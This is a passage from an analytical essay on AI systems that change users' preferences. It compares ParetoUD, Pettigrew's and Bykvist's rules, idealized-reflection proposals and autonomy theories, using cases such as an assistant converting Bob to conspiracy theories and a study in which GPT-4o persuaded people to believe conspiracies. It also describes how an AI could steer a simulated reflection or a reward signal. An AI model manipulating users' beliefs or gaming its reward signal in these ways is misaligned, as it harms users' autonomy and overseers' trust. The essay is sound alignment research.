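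A safeguard could flag an AI when it moves people's preferences away from what they would have been without it. This baseline only needs to be tolerable, which it probably is for many news readers. It is not tolerable for someone on the way to addiction, and the safeguard would raise a flag just as the AI began to help him. Even with a tolerable baseline, a reading tutor whose pupils come to love novels and a recommender whose users come to love conspiracy theories could shift preferences equally far from it. The safeguard would flag both systems, and a reviewer would need some other standard to decide which to stop.

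## Requiring agreement among a person's possible preferences

We can distinguish the reading tutor from the conspiracy recommender by asking whether any of the user's possible selves would object. A pupil who wants to read better welcomes the tutor both at the start and after she has come to love novels. Natural Bob objects to the conspiracy theories, however much the converted Bob enjoys them. Carroll and colleagues propose an objective based on this difference. It treats no single evaluative state as correct, and it lets the AI influence a person only if none of that person's possible selves would rather the AI had done nothing.

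### Better than inaction by everyone's ratings

For each evaluative state θ, let EU_θ(π) be the total that a person in that state would on average give to policy π:

EU_θ(π) = E_π[Σ R(θ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)], summed over t = 0 to H − 1.

Each self rates the whole history, including the steps at which the person is in some other state. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ.

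A state is reachable if at least one policy gives it some chance of occurring at some step. The agreement requirement comes from game theory, where a participation constraint requires that no party to a deal would prefer to have stayed out of it. Here the parties are one person's possible selves.

Inaction always passes, since it ties with itself. Carroll and colleagues therefore also require Pareto efficiency, so that the AI doesn't settle for inaction when something better is available. The AI must choose a passing policy that no other passing policy beats. One policy beats another if every self rates it at least as high and at least one self rates it higher. Carroll and colleagues call the combined objective ParetoUD.

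Suppose the AI interacts with Bob for three steps and shows him conspiracies at k of them. Natural Bob's total is 30 − 110k, and the theorist's is −300 + 200k.

| Steps with conspiracies | Natural Bob's total | Theorist's total | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −300 | Yes |
| 1 | −80 | −100 | No |
| 2 | −190 | 100 | No |
| 3 | −300 | 300 | No |

Only inaction satisfies the rule. Randomising doesn't help, because any chance of showing Bob conspiracies lowers natural Bob's expected total. The theorist gains 200 points from each exposure, but the rule compares each self's ratings only with that self's other ratings. His gains therefore cannot offset natural Bob's losses, even if his ratings are multiplied by a thousand.

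ParetoUD also protects Bob if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives. He would recover if left alone, so natural Bob is still reachable and still has a veto. The protection holds even if a second assistant is showing him conspiracies, because natural Bob loses 110 points from each exposure the first assistant adds.

A drawback is that the AI often does nothing. Diana has the same numbers as Bob, so her trainer is never allowed to nudge her. Derek's assistant can't push him to write, because the unhappy poet he would become would object. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if inaction is the only option that meets the requirement, designers should consider whether to build the system at all. This is good advice for a conspiracy feed, but less helpful for a personal trainer. The man on his way to a gambling addiction fares a little better than under natural shifts reward, because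 his earlier self can stop the AI from helping him bet. However, his future addicted self can also stop it from helping him quit.

### When influence passes

In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI can recommend either career or do nothing, and Taylor will come to prefer whichever career it recommends. These numbers are illustrative, but they follow the order of preference in the example.

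| Who is rating | Stay stuck | Cook | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor, undecided | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 5 | 10 |

No policy is best by all three selves' ratings, so the problem is normatively ambiguous. But all three rate staying stuck as worst, so both careers meet the requirement, and neither ranks above the other.

ParetoUD leaves the choice between them to the AI. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a rule from social choice theory could divide the gains fairly among the selves, though most such rules would need the selves' ratings to be on a common scale. Without such a rule, a company that takes advertising money from a cookery school could have its assistant recommend cooking to every user in Taylor's position, and none of those users' possible selves would prefer to have had no recommendation.

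Requiring agreement can also permit influence that leaves someone worse off. Carroll and colleagues report that ParetoUD has Charlie's assistant frighten him into aiming for three units of water, a result they find hard to assess. The frightened Charlie is anxious and rates his situation at −5, compared with −1 before. But he would rather drink two units than one, so he doesn't object to the influence. His anxiety is part of his evaluative state and seems to lower his rating of both histories equally, so it doesn't change which one he prefers. The rule compares what each self thinks should happen and ignores how bad it is to be that self.

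### Who gets a veto

Carroll and colleagues' definition of "reachable" creates a difficulty they don't raise. A state counts as reachable if some policy could produce it, even if the AI would never follow that policy. A more capable AI can produce more evaluative states, and a policy is ruled out if it fails under any one of them.

Suppose an upgrade makes Taylor's assistant persuasive enough to turn Taylor into a contented drifter, who rates staying stuck at 10 and either career at 0. Neither career now passes, so the assistant must leave Taylor undecided, even though it doesn't intend to create the drifter and nothing about Taylor or the two careers has changed. The upgrade may also give the assistant new actions, some of which may pass. But as long as the old selves remain reachable, adding new selves can only remove old policies from those that pass.

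Carroll and colleagues point out that adding a state makes unambiguous desirability harder to satisfy and Pareto efficiency easier. If the AI could talk Taylor into either job but only cooking would change Taylor's tastes, cooking would be the only efficient policy, because undecided Taylor is indifferent between the jobs and Taylor the cook would prefer cooking. If the AI could also turn Taylor into a keen teacher, both careers would be efficient, and Pareto efficiency would no longer determine which one the AI should choose.

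The list of vetoes can also shrink. If an earlier assistant had converted Bob permanently, natural Bob would no longer be reachable, and the theorist would be the only self with a veto. ParetoUD would then have the next assistant show him conspiracies at every step. ParetoUD therefore protects natural Bob only if Bob can still recover when the assistant arrives.

For a given starting point and set of AI abilities, the list of the person's possible selves is the same whichever policy the AI follows. The person's initial self and every self that could arise if the AI did nothing are on the list whatever the AI's abilities. These selves provide most of the protection against a powerful AI, while the selves that only the AI could produce mainly make it more cautious.

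One repair is to consult only the selves that exist before and after the influence. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) discusses tests of this kind for governments that nudge their citizens, and Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of Pettigrew's proposal to policies with many steps. Under the before-and-after version, the drifter's preferences don't count when judging the policy that makes Taylor a cook, because neither that policy nor inaction would produce a drifter. But the AI still influences what the later self prefers. If it can make that self approve of anything, only the earlier self's judgement restrains it.

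Another fix is to ignore very unlikely states. Under the current definition, a state with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring has the same veto as the person's present self, and an assistant that talks freely with people could probably produce many such states. A probability threshold would exclude them, but someone would have to set it. It would also have to apply to each policy separately, since an AI that tried to create the drifter might be almost certain to succeed.

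Finding out what is on the list would also be difficult. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning the possible reward functions by questioning a large and varied group of people, assuming that different people can be in the same evaluative state. But nobody has yet been in a state that only a future AI could produce, so a survey would miss the vetoes that a new system adds.

### Averaging the selves

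A veto gives a self that barely minds as much power as one that minds a great deal. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a draft of the book he published in 2019, instead treats a person as a group of selves whose values should be averaged. He is concerned with how people should make their own decisions, but a designer could give an AI the same rule. The value of an option a is

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ Uₛ,ᵢ(a).

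Here s is one complete way things might go, including what the person values at each time i. Uₛ,ᵢ(a) is how good the outcome is by the values held at time i, and P(s | a) is the probability the present self assigns to s if the person chooses a. The weights αₛ,ᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 within each s. Unlike ParetoUD, the rule leaves out selves that option a would never bring about.

Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She values self-direction slightly less than conformity, and conservation would suit her as she is. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now. Suppose she currently rates conservation at 6 and the police at 3, but would rate the police at 7 after joining. If her present self has weight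 α and her future self has weight 1 − α, conservation scores 6 and the police score 7 − 4α, so she should join the police if α is less than 1/4.

Pettigrew does not simply look for preferences that all the selves share, because their agreement may be superficial. Suppose natural Bob and the theorist both want the AI to show him a documentary, but natural Bob expects it to debunk the conspiracy and the theorist expects the opposite. Their ratings agree, so showing it could satisfy ParetoUD, but at most one of them will get what he hopes for. Pettigrew's rule separates values from beliefs by averaging what the selves value and combining the result with what the present self believes.

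Separating values from beliefs can protect Bob. Suppose the theorist rates conspiracy material at 102 if it is true and −98 if it is false, and is 99% sure that it is true. His overall rating is then 100, as before. Natural Bob thinks the material has only a 1% chance of being true. Combining the theorist's values with natural Bob's beliefs gives −96, so the theorist's high rating no longer counts in favour of converting Bob.

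The result depends on how the designer describes the outcomes. If the description doesn't mention whether the material is true, the formula uses the theorist's overall rating of 100, which reflects his false beliefs. Pettigrew acknowledges this sensitivity and illustrates it with the decision to adopt a child called Sophie, where the recommendation is supposed to reverse once the description includes whether she is an introvert. The draft's figures don't quite establish this, because they conflict with the beliefs it gives the parent, and the reversal disappears once they are consistent. But Bob's case shows that the sensitivity is real when a later self's beliefs don't come from evidence. The protection also ends if the AI consults Bob again after converting him, because his present beliefs are then the theorist's.

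### Who sets the weights?

Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to the weights given to different selves. He considers whether people owe something to past selves whose efforts they benefit from, and whether they may give less weight to more distant selves. One defence of such discounting is Parfit's view that psychological connections come in degrees. Discounting can lead people to make a series of choices that leaves them open to exploitation, but Pettigrew denies that this makes it irrational.

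Considerations like these don't produce exact weights, and the right choice can depend on the weights. Blandine, another of Pettigrew's characters, wanted for years to be a musician, but has lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. If her preferences from every year of her adult life counted equally, the past ones might outweigh the rest, and she would join the band. If only her present and future preferences counted, she would probably go to university.

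L. A. Paul objects that people often cannot know the utilities that such a calculation requires. Her example in *Transformative Choice* is becoming a parent, a transformative experience. People cannot work out in advance how valuable it will be to them. One reply is to treat unknown utilities like any other unknown, listing the possibilities and using other parents' testimony to help assign probabilities. Paul answers that such a choice would be inauthentic because the person would rely on how strangers turned out instead of on her own grasp of the life she was choosing. Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's framework a significant step forward, but note that Paul did not find it convincing.

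An assistant with records of thousands of new parents might estimate these utilities better than most couples could. But if it steered a couple towards parenthood on that basis, the decision would be even less their own.

An AI that can influence its user may also be able to change how much the user cares about their past and future selves. These weights affect how the user rates what the AI does, so they are part of θ. Suppose natural Bob gives his present self weight α and his later self the rest. With his usual ratings, doing nothing scores 10 per step, and converting him scores −100α + 100(1 − α), or 100 − 200α, so the AI should convert him if α is below 45%. If α is 60%, the AI should not convert him. But if the AI first persuades him to live more for the future, and α falls to 30%, converting him scores 40 and becomes the better choice, even though the AI has not changed his opinion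 of conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues worry that even reasonable weights could produce inconsistent plans if a person resets them at every decision. They also question whether weights can be kept separate from utilities. Natural Bob's −100 already reflects his low opinion of becoming a happy conspiracy theorist, so giving that future self a separate weight may override a judgement he has already made.

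If a designer fixed the weights when the interaction begins, the assistant could no longer gain by changing how much Bob cares about his future, but it could still change the selves whose values it averages. For example, if it made the theorist so fervent that he rated conspiracy material at 1,000, natural Bob would need at least 90% of the weight to be safe. The formula allows weights to differ between possible futures, so a designer could give the theorist no weight in any future where the assistant had manipulated Bob. But the designer would then need an independent account of which changes count as manipulation.

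### Asking the person who lives the life

In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) proposes a rule for prudent choice that needs no weights for earlier selves. Like his account of well-being, it compares how a person would feel about each life while leading it. In Pettigrew's terms, this roughly amounts to giving the future self all the weight. Under this rule, with the numbers above, Aneri should join the police, because 7 is more than 6.

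Bykvist's rule handles Charlie better than ParetoUD does because it counts his anxiety. Since −5 is worse than −1, the assistant should not frighten him. But under this rule, the AI should still convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues object that this approach relies on the judgement of future selves, which is doubtful if someone may have influenced them improperly.

The table compares the three rules. The version of Pettigrew's rule shown uses fixed weights and leaves out past selves. Pettigrew's and Bykvist's rules both need a common scale for the ratings.

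| Rule | Bob | Charlie | Fixed whichever policy the AI follows | Not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Frighten | The inaction baseline and the list of vetoes | The list, if the AI's abilities or the starting point change |
| Pettigrew | Convert if α is below 45% | Frighten if α is above 80% | The weights | The later selves whose values it averages |
| Bykvist | Convert | Leave alone | Only the instruction to ask whoever lives the life | Who that person is |

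The threshold for Charlie is a weight of 80% on his initial self, because the weighted average of that self's rating of the result, 0, and his frightened self's, −5, then equals the −1 for inaction. With these numbers, any weight between 45% and 80% on the present self protects both men. Neither ParetoUD nor Bykvist's rule protects both. But if the AI can make the theorist rate conspiracy material at 1,000, protecting Bob requires a weight of at least 90%, and with that weight the assistant should, under this rule, frighten Charlie.

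## What people would want after idealized reflection

Pettigrew's weights and ParetoUD's vetoes both use people's ratings even when those ratings rest on mistakes. The converted Bob wants more conspiracy material largely because he thinks the material is true. A designer could instead ask what Bob would want if he had the facts, thought clearly and took as long as he needed. If that question has a definite answer, it could provide a fixed basis for the AI's objective, since nothing the AI does to the actual Bob would change it.

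Carroll and colleagues call the resulting objective privileged reward:

U_PR(ξ) = Σ R(θ*; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over t = 0 to H − 1.

Here θ* is the one evaluative state the designer treats as correct, whether or not the person is ever in it. The formula does not specify how to find θ*, a problem philosophers had worked on for decades before anyone applied it to AI.

### From the ideal observer to the idealized self

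In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that when we call an act right, we make a claim about how any ideal observer would react to it. Such an observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, is impartial and dispassionate, reasons consistently, and is otherwise a normal person. The observer has no special connection with Bob, so the theory is better suited to questions of right and wrong than to questions about what would be good for Bob.

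Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* started from a person's own desires. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant available information to mind. He excluded some influences from this process, including several that an AI assistant could use: another person's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced moods.

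A fully informed Alice would have no use for a book on nutrition, but she might want the actual Alice to read one. In *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values* (both 1986), Peter Railton therefore identified a person's good with what a fully informed version of him would want his actual self to want, rather than what that version would want for himself. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, but doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. The informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear liquids.

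Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm recommended theories of this type as a promising source of goals for very capable AI in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). Two proposals had already tried to make the idea specific. Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a very capable AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Christiano defined the AI's goal in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) as whatever one person would settle on after a very long period of reflection. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's name for specifying a goal by describing a process that would determine it.

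| | Coherent extrapolated volition | Christiano's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | All currently existing humans | A mathematical model of one person's brain |
| What process runs | A prediction of what people would want with the AI's knowledge and speed of thought, perfect self-knowledge and more self-control | The modelled person reflects for centuries in a specified environment with powerful computers |
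| What comes out | Whatever most of them would want in common | A utility function for the AI to maximise |

The entries for coherent extrapolated volition follow Yudkowsky's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. He intends the proposal only for extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it with a complicated target. The 2004 version also includes what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together, so their meta-preferences affect the result.

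Christiano claimed that his proposal was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog essay critical of the proposal, compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰". That number is definite but extremely hard to calculate exactly. An AI would likewise have to estimate what the modelled person would conclude.

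### When idealization removes the circle

Write θ* = I(x), where x is the information about the person that goes into the idealization and I is the procedure. The AI cannot change this standard if three conditions hold:

- x describes the person as they were before the AI could influence them.
- Someone other than the AI has specified I before the AI acts.
- I(x) comes out the same whichever policy the AI follows, so the AI does not supply, select or steer anything in the reflection.

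Under these conditions θ* is uninfluenceable, as Armstrong, Leike and colleagues define the term, so the AI can learn about it but cannot alter it. An AI that converts Bob next week doesn't change what last week's Bob would have concluded after studying the evidence.

The first condition is unnecessary if reflection leads to the same conclusions from every state the AI could put the person in. If natural Bob and converted Bob would both reject the conspiracy theories after reflection, the AI can start from either. Otherwise, the starting date matters as much as it did under initial reward, because reflection that starts from converted Bob may only give him better arguments for the conspiracy theories.

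The third condition is easy to break by accident. Coherent extrapolated volition is based on what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, but what an AI knows depends on what it has chosen to investigate. If it never looked into the side effects of a plan, the idealized people judging the plan wouldn't know about them either. A designer could avoid this by specifying that the idealized people know a body of evidence that doesn't depend on the AI, or that they know all the facts, including those the AI doesn't know.

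Christiano's version could break the same condition, because the modelled person has powerful computers and might use them to predict the behaviour of the AI that will adopt their conclusions. If the AI can work out how the person would react to such predictions, it could follow a policy that leads them to choose a goal that is easy to achieve. The output would then depend on the AI's policy, even though the AI sends no message into the model. Instructing the modelled person to ignore the AI would prevent this, if they followed the instruction for centuries.

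Someone has to estimate θ*, even if it is perfectly independent. An AI that really aims at I(x) has no reason to bias its estimate, because acting on a wrong estimate would tend to lower its score. But developers can train a system only on signals they can measure. If the signal is the result of a reflection that the AI simulates, or a report from someone who reflected with the AI's help, the AI can raise its score by influencing that signal, even though θ* is defined to be independent.

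### Telling preferences from mistakes

Idealization is supposed to remove people's errors and keep their preferences, which requires telling the two apart. Suppose Alice keeps ordering fast food. She may want to be healthy but have a weak will, or she may want fast food and be thinking clearly. She could even hate fast food and reliably do the opposite of what she wants, though that would be absurd. All three explanations predict the same orders.

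Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed how general this problem is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner represents how rational the person is, including any biases. Someone who knew everything about the person's behaviour, π, including how they would act in situations they never meet, would know only that

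p(R) = π.

For every reward function R, some planner satisfies this equation, such as the one that produces π regardless of R. A complete record of behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't solve the problem, because some of the simplest explanations are useless:

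- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they in fact do.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational and wants to avoid doing exactly what they in fact do.
- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces their behaviour anyway.

Each of these takes little more to write down than the behaviour itself. A realistic account has to describe the person's preferences and biases separately, so it will probably be more complicated.

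This result covers only what follows from behaviour and simplicity, and it doesn't show that people have no preferences. Most of us can often tell when a friend is acting against her own wishes, but we do it by assuming, for instance, that what Alice says calmly in the morning counts for more than what she orders at midnight. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and more observation of the same kind can't replace them. Idealized Alice will want the diet if the designer treats her cravings as the bias, but she may want the burger if the designer decides the bias is her anxiety about her health.

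Christiano's proposal seems to avoid this choice by modeling the whole person and leaving them to sort out their own biases. The discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, a talk about a rival proposal, includes the objection that a simulation of the whole person contains everything that distorts their reasoning, along with their ability to reason about norms. Centuries of reflection might correct some of those distortions, but someone who mostly looks for flattering arguments could spend that time finding more convincing ones.

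### Full information, several endpoints

Even if the designer has decided what counts as a mistake, learning all the facts may still not determine what the person would want. The order of learning needn't affect beliefs, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a factor for each new piece of evidence, and the product is the same in any order. Tastes and attachments don't follow such a rule, so what the person ends up wanting may depend on which facts they learn first.

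The same experiences can leave a person with different preferences depending on their order. The *Overcooked* player's taste θ moves halfway towards 1 with each onion she delivers and halfway towards 0 with each plate. Suppose she starts at θ = 0 and must try both jobs to be fully informed. If she delivers a plate and then an onion, she ends at ½. A soup's three onions are then worth 1.5 points to her and its plate 0.5, so she prefers the onions. If she delivers the onion first, she ends at ¼. The three onions together are then worth 0.75 points, the same as the plate, so she is indifferent.

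More reflection removes some of this arbitrariness. If she keeps alternating between onions and plates, each round divides the effect of her starting tastes by four, so it soon makes almost no difference whether she began at 0 or 1. Her taste settles into a cycle of ⅔ after each onion and ⅓ after each plate. She prefers onions at both points, so her ranking is stable, although the strength of her preference keeps changing.

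But that ranking depends on the schedule. If each round is one onion followed by nine plates, she finishes every round at about 0.001 and strongly prefers plates. An AI that chose the schedule could therefore determine which job she ends up preferring, and still truthfully report that she had tried both many times.

What people would want after idealized reflection may also depend on how the information is presented. David Velleman argued in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that the same facts can move people differently depending on how they represent them. A person may react one way to statistics about an operation and another to a film of it, even if both convey the same facts. Presenting the facts in every possible way doesn't help unless someone also decides how much each presentation should count.

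David Sobel raised a harder problem in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare two lives properly, the informed self has to know what each is like to live. If she samples them one after the other, her memory of the first will affect her experience of the second. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she must recover her memories of them all at the end to compare them, and it isn't clear that those memories would represent each life fairly. A well-informed person also can't sample some lives at all. For example, someone who knows every religion in detail can't find out what it is like to have known only one and never doubted it.

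Connie Rosati added in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that anyone able to take in so much information would have to be a very different person. The actual person could then reasonably ask why that person's preferences should settle what is good for her. Sobel worried that the informed self might see the actual self's life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and want it to end. The problem is worse for coherent extrapolated volition, because its idealized people can think as fast as the AI and know everything it knows.

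Idealizing less can reduce the strangeness, but then someone has to decide how much reflection is enough. However long a period they choose, a longer one might reveal a mistake.

### Who chooses the procedure?

If different procedures lead to different results, a designer needs a reason to choose one over another. One reason would be that a procedure is best whatever a person values. Giving the person full information seems to meet that standard when their goal is already settled. Lonnie wants to feel better, and he can work out how from the facts about milk. Facts are less decisive when goals conflict. Alice could know everything about fast food and heart disease and still have to decide how much pleasure she would give up for a longer life.

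The person could choose the procedure, but natural Bob might want fact-checkers to brief him, while the theorist would exclude them as part of the conspiracy. Someone who is torn about her diet may be just as torn about whether she judges food better when calm or hungry. Even if she has a settled opinion about procedures, it is unclear why it should overrule her opinions about food, since she could be mistaken about either.

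The designer could instead ask which procedure the person would choose after idealized reflection. But this is circular again, even if no AI influences the person, because one needs a procedure to discover which procedure to use. It isn't enough to require that people approve of a procedure after completing it. A theorist who had spent a century reflecting with other theorists would probably recommend the experience, and so would a Bob who had spent a century reflecting with fact-checkers. Both procedures are self-ratifying, as were both constant policies towards Bob.

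In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked the more basic question of why idealized attitudes should have any authority. We trust a witness who stood close by in good light because those conditions help people see what happened. If there are independent facts about what is good for Derek, careful reflection may similarly help him discover them. But many idealization theorists deny that there are such facts and think that something is good for Derek because he would want it under ideal conditions. Enoch argued that these theorists can't justify the conditions by saying that they help Derek get the right answer, and that without some other justification the idealization looks like a way to avoid awkward cases.

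Sobel replied in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that an uninformed desire may not be for the thing it seems to be for. Lonnie wants milk as he imagines it, soothing and familiar, but the milk he would get is different. Information makes his desire fit its object, which is a reason to inform him even if nothing is good independently of what people want.

Sobel's reply is a good defence of correcting people's factual errors. It gives less support to imagining that they had reflected for centuries or grown up further together, since either could replace their concerns with new ones. An AI designer can also set the philosophical dispute aside and treat the idealized verdict as evidence of what is good for someone. This avoids Enoch's challenge, but the designer then has to admit that θ* may be wrong.

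### A correct standard and the actual Derek

Suppose the designer has solved all these problems and θ* is correct. Fully informed Derek knows that a poet's life will make him miserable and thinks it is worth having anyway. The assistant pushes the actual Derek to write under privileged reward, as it does under initial reward, and keeps pushing after he has come to dislike the life and no longer shares the preferences in θ*. Carroll and colleagues list this among the objective's weaknesses. It can happen whenever the outcome ranked highest under θ* changes the person, because the AI gets no reward for keeping the person in agreement with θ*.

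Under initial reward, one could blame the result on Derek's early ignorance. If θ* is correct, a defender could say the result must be right, because the informed Derek took his later misery into account.

However, the formula may not let him take it into account, because its reward functions reflect changes in preference only indirectly. Railton's question suits the case better because it concerns what the informed Derek would want for the man who will actually have to live as a reluctant poet.

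A designer could represent the answer with a rule, U*(ξ), that scores the whole history, including Derek's evaluative states. Suppose it gives 10 points for each step at which Derek writes and subtracts c points if he is averse to writing at that step. Over a long enough period, the assistant should push him to write if c is below 10 and leave him alone if c is above 10. The rule is still fixed, but it now allows that a worthwhile life may not be worth forcing on someone who hates it.

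If c is 5, the assistant will still override Derek by deferring to a version of him who doesn't exist and whom he cannot question. His complaints might be the best available evidence that the designer has θ* wrong. An assistant that is uncertain about θ* can learn from them, but only if its designer hasn't already assumed that they result from the actual Derek's poor judgement. Whether he is entitled to make his own mistakes is a separate question about autonomy, which finding a better θ* would not answer.

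### Agreement between procedures, and smaller corrections

Defenders of idealization can reply that the choice of procedure matters less if most reasonable procedures agree. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal relies on people's wishes only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", and he called unpredictability in the extrapolation "spread". Partial agreement can be enough. The cook's alternating schedule established that she preferred onions, though not how much she liked them. Likewise, if every reasonable procedure ends with Bob not wanting to be deceived, an AI can act on that without knowing what else he would want.

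Nobody knows how much agreement to expect. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue against counting on most people to converge on the correct moral views and be motivated to act on them, even in favourable conditions. They are concerned with the direction of a whole society, which is a harder case than one man's media diet but close to the one coherent extrapolated volition has to handle. Where procedures give different results, the AI needs some other rule, and that choice also needs a justification.

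A more modest reply is to correct only specific factual beliefs, as Pettigrew's rule did when it combined the theorist's values with natural Bob's beliefs. The table uses the theorist's ratings of conspiracy material from that example (102 if it is true, −98 if it is false) and assumes the opposite ratings for being left alone (−102 and 98). It gives his overall ratings before and after the correction.

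| Probability that the material is true | AI shows conspiracies | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (the theorist's belief) | 100 | −100 |
| 1% (what the evidence supports) | −96 | 96 |

This single correction protects Bob even if the AI first meets him after an earlier assistant has permanently converted him, a situation in which initial reward and ParetoUD both failed. It also doesn't require anyone to imagine a Bob who has reflected for centuries.

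The correction needs a standard of evidence that the AI doesn't control and that the converted Bob may reject. It also works only when a change in someone's preferences depends on a false belief. Derek's hatred of writing and Taylor's love of cooking don't depend on false beliefs, so correcting their beliefs might leave their ratings unchanged.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello and colleagues, provides some evidence about what happens when an AI supplies the corrections. In the study, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded with evidence to each person's reasons for believing it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

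Costello and colleagues then tested the opposite instruction in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). When told to argue for a conspiracy theory, GPT-4o raised people's belief in it about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against one. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories.

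These experiments measured only beliefs, but they suggest that a conversation that feels like reflection can move a person in either direction, depending on instructions the person may never see. A rule requiring accuracy would help, and people could check whether the AI was following it. But the AI would still choose which accurate information to present, and it could probably push Derek towards poetry or away from it using only true stories about poets.

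## Autonomy as a test of how preferences were formed

If an assistant tells Derek only true stories about poets, he may end up loving the writing life or dreading it, depending on which stories it picks. Checking his beliefs for errors would reveal no fault in either preference. Anyone who still objects is objecting to how Derek formed his preference, and philosophers usually discuss such objections in terms of autonomy, or self-government. A preference is autonomous if it is the person's own, in a sense that a theory of autonomy has to explain. A designer could use such a theory as a filter, so that the AI serves people's autonomous preferences and ignores the rest.

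Some conditions for autonomy concern only the evaluative state a person ends up in. An AI that could produce any evaluative state could meet all of these conditions, however it produced the state. Other conditions concern the history ξ that led to the state. If the AI deceived Bob on Tuesday, nothing it does to him on Wednesday can change that, so it can meet a condition against deception only by not deceiving him. Most theories of autonomy combine both kinds of condition, so working out whether an AI could pass a given test by changing the person takes some care.

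### Endorsing one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) compares three drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to be moved by the craving. The willing addict is glad of the craving and, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever it took to get it back if he lost it. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which of his desires should move him. For Frankfurt, a person exercises freedom of the will by bringing the desire he acts on into line with the desire he wants to act on. Gerald Dworkin similarly defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept or try to change them in light of higher-order ones.

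Natural Bob would not want to become someone who craves conspiracy theories. If the AI changed only his taste in videos, he would watch conspiracy videos and hate that he did, like the unwilling addict. To pass Frankfurt's test, the AI would also have to change what Bob wants to want. The test therefore gives a capable AI a reason to alter him more deeply.

A defender could reply that Bob did not make his desires match himself. Frankfurt writes, in a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, that people feel a lack of freedom when they realise that such a match is "only a happy chance". But the converted Bob needn't realise this. Frankfurt also accepts at the end of the same paper that someone else could be responsible for a person's having a free will.

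Marilyn Friedman raised a different problem, which Colburn (2011) describes in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*. A woman brought up to obey her husband strongly prefers not to wash the dishes, but she also has a strong higher-order preference not to have such disobedient preferences. Dworkin's account seems to favour her wish to be obedient, although her dislike of washing dishes may be the more independent of the two. Colburn argues that being higher-order does not give a preference special authority, since people can acquire such preferences through brainwashing or by resigning themselves to the few options their society allows.

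Requiring all of a person's desires to fit together doesn't help much. Christman (1991) points out in *Autonomy and Personal History* that severe enough conditioning could give someone a coherent set of desires, or even a coherent life plan, that came entirely from her manipulators. The requirement would make an AI's task harder, because it would have to change more of the person at once, but the AI could still meet the requirement by changing her.

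There is some evidence that people approve of interactions that could reduce their autonomy. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations with Claude, found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. Rating one conversation is very different from endorsing it on reflection, but developers can collect ratings easily and are likely to train on them.

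### Adapting to what is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made the fable the standard example of an adaptive preference, which a person forms, without noticing, in response to the available options. Elster used it to criticise utilitarianism. If only the satisfaction of wants matters, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. The *Overcooked* robot changes the cook's preferences in much the same way, by blocking her way to the plates until she comes to prefer onions.

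Elster didn't think all adaptation was bad. He contrasted it with character planning, in which people who know their limits deliberately shape their wants to fit them. Colburn finds several versions of the contrast in Elster's work and argues that none of them succeeds:

- Adaptation may be "purely causal". But character planning has causes too.
- Adaptation may be unconscious. But people don't consciously cultivate hunger or the wish to sleep either, and these are no threat to autonomy.
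- Drives may shape adaptive preferences, whereas meta-preferences shape planned ones. But this brings back Friedman's obedient wife.

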